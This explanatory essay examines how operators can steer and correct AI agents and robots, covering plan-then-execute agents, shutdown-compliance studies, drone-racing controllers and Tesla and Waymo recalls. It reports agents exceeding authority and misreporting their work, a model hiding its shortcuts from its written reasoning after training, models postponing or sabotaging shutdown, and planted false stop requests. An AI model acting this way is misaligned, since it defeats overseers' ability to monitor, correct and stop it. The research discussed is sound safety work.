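On Mars, the approved plan determined the waypoints because a separate program carried it out. Most language-model agents rely on a model to interpret their plans, and it may do so badly. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 235 of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan ended in a wrong result. In about half of those, the assistant got a detail of an action wrong, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but letting them edit only the plan did not raise it.

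In the Microsoft agent, an ordinary program tracks the current step. After each action, a language model judges whether the step is complete and whether the plan needs to change, and writes the next command. An edited step therefore reaches the model, but the model still interprets the step and determines when it is complete. Four of the 12 participants found that the agent followed plans faithfully. Three were disappointed that it didn't adopt their changes, and one of them felt that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

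As a second safeguard, which doesn't depend on the plan, the program asks the user for permission before an action that can't be undone, such as uploading a file. Like the output filters on robots, this checks what the agent is about to do. A language model classifies the unclear cases, so the safeguard can miss some. Half of the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and people who see too many such requests may stop reading them.

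Users' accounts suggest that these failures also occur outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected reports of agents that departed from users' requests, exceeded their authority or misrepresented what they had done.

Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it had improved much more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

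Two of an operator's ways of steering a model, training it and checking its plans, can therefore interfere with each other. If developers train a model until its plans contain nothing objectionable, the plans may become less useful for predicting what it will do.

A network can also plan without writing anything down. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a world model or a search procedure. The researchers could read from its internal activity which way it would later push the boxes, and when they altered that activity, it followed a different route. The network was therefore using an internal plan, not just reacting to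 each position.

Language models do this too. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed one of those words, the model wrote a line that led to another. These results give some support to Wentworth's hope of finding and redirecting a planner inside a network, though the researchers changed only short plans in narrow tasks and did not give either network a new long-term goal. The results also show that a written plan need not contain all of an agent's planning.

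### Do agents stop when asked?

Stopping is the simplest correction, because the user doesn't have to explain what the agent should do instead. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stop when asked by replaying recorded programming work to a model, inserting a request to stop at a random point, and recording the response. The study used 50 tasks from each of three collections, six kinds of request and ten positions per task, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. A model failed if it postponed the shutdown, refused it or simply continued the task.

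An agent has good reason to doubt a stop request that appears mid-task, since an attacker could have planted it. The researchers therefore let the models check whether the request carried a trusted operator's digital signature. They also ran a smaller set of tests without this option. In another set, they hid a false stop request in a file or database result, and the right response was to ignore it.

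| Model | Terminal tasks, with signature check: failed to stop | Terminal tasks, no check: failed to stop | Real developers' sessions, with check: failed to stop | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
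| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 |

When the models could check a signature, four of the seven almost always stopped. Without the check, models tended either to ignore genuine requests or to obey false ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but failed to stop for 23% of the genuine ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both. Signatures let an agent reject false requests and still obey its operator, without any change to the model's parameters.

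The wording of a request also affected whether the agents stopped, in ways an operator would find hard to guess. On the developers' sessions, Qwen failed to stop for 18.2% of plain requests to stop now, compared with 6.1% of requests overall. Kimi failed most often when told that production systems were down, not stopping for 7.4% of those requests. On SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, the request that failed most often was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and had to terminate. In one such case, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

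### Unfinished tasks or misread instructions

Researchers disagree about what such failures show. The best-known experiment is in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). While solving simple math problems on a computer, a model learned that the machine would shut down before the work was finished. The model could find and alter the program that performed the shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged that program even when instructed not to interfere. The sabotage rate reached 97% in some versions of the test.

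One reading is that the models were pursuing a goal and prevented the shutdown because it would have left the problems unsolved, much as the hospital robot blocked the control room door to make more deliveries. Another reading is that they had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and misjudged which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined an early version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the resistance disappeared when they told the models that shutdown took priority even if problems remained unsolved.

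Schlatter and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference, which supports the second reading. But models followed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules. If the resistance came only from uncertainty about whose instruction took priority, putting it there should have increased compliance.

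The later tests by Biyani and colleagues provide evidence for both readings. Adding the signature check cut Kimi's failures on terminal tasks from 29.1% to 3.9%, so most of those failures probably came from uncertainty about the request. But the version with the check also gave the models clearer instructions and a definite way to stop, so the signature check may not explain the whole drop. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks like a mistake.

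Other failures are harder to explain as misunderstandings. In those same sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. About a quarter of the failing responses put the task first. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its completed repair. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behavior, and about half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no stated reason.

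Clearer instructions and signatures should fix the problem when an agent misunderstands a request to stop. An agent that understands the request and still puts its task first needs different training, or an off switch that it can't reach.

The low rates in the replayed sessions also apply only to requests to stop that had already arrived. The models had no chance to tamper with a shutdown program or influence whether anyone asked them to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

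## What steerability costs in performance, and how mixed designs share the work

Language-model agents combine a trained network with plans that people can edit. Many robots and self-driving cars also combine trained networks with planning, largely because planning every action during use takes a lot of computing. Planning also requires an accurate world model and an objective simple enough to optimize in the time available. The Perseverance rover can spend six seconds on a round of planning, but a racing drone needs 50 or more commands a second.

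### Planners against a trained policy in a drone race

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared two planners with a trained policy at flying a small drone through a series of gates as fast as possible:

- Trajectory tracking works out the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours of computing. During the flight, MPC keeps the drone as close as it can to its planned position at each moment.
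- Contouring control gives MPC a path without a timetable. At every step, it plans how to get far along the path without straying from it.
- The trained policy learned in a simulator, where it earned a reward for getting closer to the next gate.

The table gives the average lap time and the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
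| Simulator with a simple drone model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Both planners used the simple model, and the policy was trained on it. In that simulator, trajectory tracking was the fastest when it succeeded, but it crashed the real drone immediately after launch. The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls slightly behind has no power left to catch up, and its planned position keeps moving away from it. Engineers can leave a margin by planning with less than full thrust. In an earlier project, a planner that did this succeeded every time, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, about 14% slower than the trained policy, which failed in 15% of its real attempts.

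Song and colleagues tested two explanations for the policy's success. One was that training is a better way to optimize. They trained a policy on the planner's own objective, staying close to the timed trajectory, and it did this less accurately than MPC. The other explanation was that the policy had a better objective. To test this, they used the same training algorithm with both objectives. In the realistic simulator, the policy trained to follow the trajectory failed, while the policy trained to make progress toward the gates passed all of them. The better objective was

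$$r=\|g-p_{\text{before}}\|-\|g-p_{\text{after}}\|-0.01\,\|\omega\|$$

Here g is the center of the next gate, p is the drone's position before and after a step, and ω is its rate of rotation. A drone that moves from 8 to 7.8 meters away from the gate earns 0.2 points, minus a small penalty for rotating. It also loses 10 points for a crash and gains 10 for finishing. This objective doesn't require the drone to be at a given place at a given time, so if it gets pushed off course, it can head for the gate from wherever it is.

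Standard MPC solvers can't optimize this objective because they usually need a smooth one, and this one jumps when the drone crashes or the next gate becomes the target. Designers therefore give the planner a substitute, such as a trajectory or a path. Planners that simulate many random variations, like Nav2's, can handle such jumps, but they need so much computing power and memory that they are hard to run on a small onboard computer, according to *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023).

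Following an explicit path slowed the planners, but it also makes them easier to steer. An operator who wants the drone to stay farther from a gate can see the path and move it. With the trained policy, someone would have to change the reward and retrain.

In this case, retraining could be the faster way to adapt to a new course. A policy for another course took ten minutes to train on an ordinary workstation, whereas computing a new time-optimal trajectory takes hours, and an expert had to tune contouring control by hand at the track. But retraining requires a fast simulator whose results carry over to the real machine, which is harder to build for a robot that works among people.

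Later work suggests that trained policies have less of an advantage in gentler tasks. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) found that earlier comparisons had often favored trained policies by giving them better access to the definition of the task, representative data for tuning, and information about the path ahead. They removed these advantages and had drones move the tip of a rigid arm along a path. A hand-designed controller settled closer to the target and did better in slow tasks, while the trained policy did better when the task required agility.

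That controller uses a formula and doesn't plan, so the result is better evidence about hand design than about planning. The two projects also define a fair comparison differently. Song and colleagues think the main strength of training is that it can learn from the real objective, while Kunapuli and colleagues try to give both sides the same objective.

### Replacing a planner's parts with learned ones

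Designers often replace parts of a planner with learned ones to make it faster or improve its performance. Each replacement makes a different kind of human edit less effective.

When engineers can't write accurate equations for a machine, they learn the world model from data, which makes its facts harder for the operator to correct. If someone attaches a camera to a drone, for example, they can enter the new mass in a model written as equations. A learned model may have no parameter for mass, in which case they would have to collect new flight data. It is also harder to limit future states if the model doesn't predict the quantity to be limited.

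A learned final value V saves computing time by allowing a shorter horizon, but it weakens changes to the objective until somebody updates it.

A trained policy can also save time by proposing actions, so the planner compares a few good candidates instead of thousands of random ones. But these proposals can limit the effect of the operator's edits, as the pushing agent shows. Suppose a policy trained with an effort weight of 1 proposes first pushes between 4 and 6. The operator raises the weight to 4, which makes a push of 2 the best choice. The planner scores the proposals correctly under the new weight and picks 4, the gentlest proposal, which is still twice as hard as it should be. If the operator instead caps the push at 2, the planner has to reject every proposal. Both edits would work if the planner also tried actions that the policy didn't propose.

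Learning the objective makes it harder for the operator to edit, and editing it is the most direct way to steer. A network can produce a cost function that a solver optimizes quickly, even when the real task is too irregular for the solver. But the operator then has no fixed weights to adjust and may not be able to tell what the network's numbers mean.

A limit on single actions, such as a maximum thrust, survives these replacements best, because checking it takes no prediction.

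### Where the operator can step in

In one common mixed design, a planner sets goals for a trained controller. In the hospital, a route planner could choose the corridor while a trained policy drives the robot along it. The operator can close a corridor or change the destination, and the planner will then give the controller different goals. How hard the robot brakes and how closely it passes people depend on the controller's training, so the operator can't change them unless the designers made them inputs to the controller.

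The results of mixed designs depend on how much the planner specifies. Song and colleagues trained one such policy to follow a timed trajectory, and it failed in the realistic simulator. The successful policy needed only the positions of the next gates. A detailed trajectory gives the operator more control over the route but leaves the controller less room to respond to unexpected events. This hardly matters for a slow hospital robot, which has plenty of spare power to get back on its path.

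A mixed design can also reverse the roles, with a trained policy proposing each action and a planner checking it, as in the predictive safety filter. The operator can edit the limits that the planner checks, but not how the policy chooses among the permitted actions. Suppose the policy proposes turning north when the operator has closed the north corridor. A filter that changes each action as little as possible may leave the robot stopped at the barrier with its medicines undelivered, because the policy will keep proposing to go north. To send the robot south, the planner would need the destination as well as the limits.

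Actor-critic MPC, the design that Romero and colleagues tested, puts a planner inside the trained policy. At each step, a neural network receives the drone's velocity, its orientation and the positions of the next two gates, and outputs a simple cost function. An MPC solver with a hand-written model of the drone then finds the actions that minimize that cost. Training adjusts the network until the resulting flights earn a high reward, so the designers can use the real racing objective even though the solver could not use it itself.

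On the real drone, this design averaged 5.40 seconds a lap, compared with 5.39 for an ordinary trained policy, and both succeeded in about 86% of attempts. It coped much better with a simulated gust that pushed down with one and a half times the drone's weight, which none of the controllers had met in training. It succeeded in 83% of those attempts, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary policy and none for a standard planner that tracked a trajectory. The planner inside it is expensive, however:

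| Design | Training time | Computing time per command |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained policy | 21 minutes | 0.5 ms |
| Actor-critic MPC, 2 steps ahead | 11.5 hours | 13.5 ms |
| Actor-critic MPC, 5 steps ahead | 22 hours | 37.5 ms |
| Actor-critic MPC, 10 steps ahead | 40 hours | 69.9 ms |

The drone needed a command every 20 milliseconds, so only the two-step version was fast enough. Romero and colleagues expect better-optimized code to allow faster control.

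An operator can edit the written model and the limits on thrust and rotation. The solver doesn't support limits on the drone's state, so the operator can't bar the drone from part of the arena. Changing the cost function by hand would have little effect because the network outputs a new one at the next step.

Reading the cost may not help an operator much either. In a simple hovering task, Romero and colleagues could accurately predict the cost's final terms from the value function learned in training. The cost therefore seems to mix the designers' goals with what the network learned about achieving them, so an operator can't read it as a list of preferences. Someone who wants different behavior still has to change the reward and retrain, which takes about 30 times as long as it does for the ordinary policy.

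### Two recalls of self-driving software

Self-driving cars offer a practical test because companies in the United States must describe safety defects and their remedies to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In 2022 Tesla recalled a feature that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. For example, the driver had to have enabled the feature, the car had to detect no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, and every road at the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car was supposed to stop completely.

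Tesla discussed the feature with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, decided on January 20 to disable it, and planned to start releasing the new software in early February. The feature had been in use since October 2020, so the delay before those discussions was much longer. Tesla had added the feature deliberately, so its engineers didn't have to find the cause of an unexplained fault.

In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted by Waymo, the software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. These features caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, the software sometimes classified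 a waiting car as blocking the bus and drove it on, even though nobody had edited the features themselves.

| | Tesla's rolling stops | Waymo's school-bus fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault reached the road | October 2020 | Mid-September 2025 |
| Company decided on the fix | January 20, 2022 | October 30, 2025 |
| Fix | Disable the feature | Make staying stopped for the bus take priority over moving out of the way |
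| Installation | From early February 2022 | November 5–17, 2025 |
| Vehicles | 53,822 | 3,067 |

Waymo corrected its software at least as quickly as Tesla once it decided to, and every affected car had the update within 56 days of the first known incident. But its cars continued to pass school buses. School Transportation News reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including one on January 12.

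*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes that incident. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Because the car drove on after a person's mistaken answer, changing its priorities alone could not have prevented this failure.

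In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before then, which left far more time for incidents afterward, so the timing doesn't show that the update made things worse or even that it had no effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

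Tesla's correction was easier because it could remove one permission, and the car would fall back on stopping. Waymo needed its cars to stay stopped for every school bus with active signals, which required them to recognize the signals, predict the bus's movements correctly and get correct answers from people.

Tesla's success was also narrow. The database entry *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* lists the recall as 100% complete, but that figure counts repaired vehicles and doesn't measure how they behaved at stop signs. A year later, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 vehicles because the same driving system could misbehave around intersections and didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

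The recalls don't show whether planners or trained policies are easier to correct, because neither company's report identifies which parts of its software people wrote and which came from training. Tesla's seven conditions look like a written rule, though a learned component may have judged whether a pedestrian was near. Waymo's "features" could be written rules, weights in a cost function or learned tendencies. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how its software detects stopped school buses, what criteria let a car proceed, and what had led to each violation. The recall report gives only a general answer to the last question.

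Operators can also limit where and when a car drives while engineers look for a deeper fix. Waymo did this in 2026, after its software had let cars drive into standing water on faster roads. According to an NHTSA recall notice, all affected cars had tighter weather restrictions and updated maps by April 20, while the full remedy was still in development. Such a restriction doesn't require changing how the car plans or learns, but it means the company can offer fewer rides. The Austin school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction, to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were enough.
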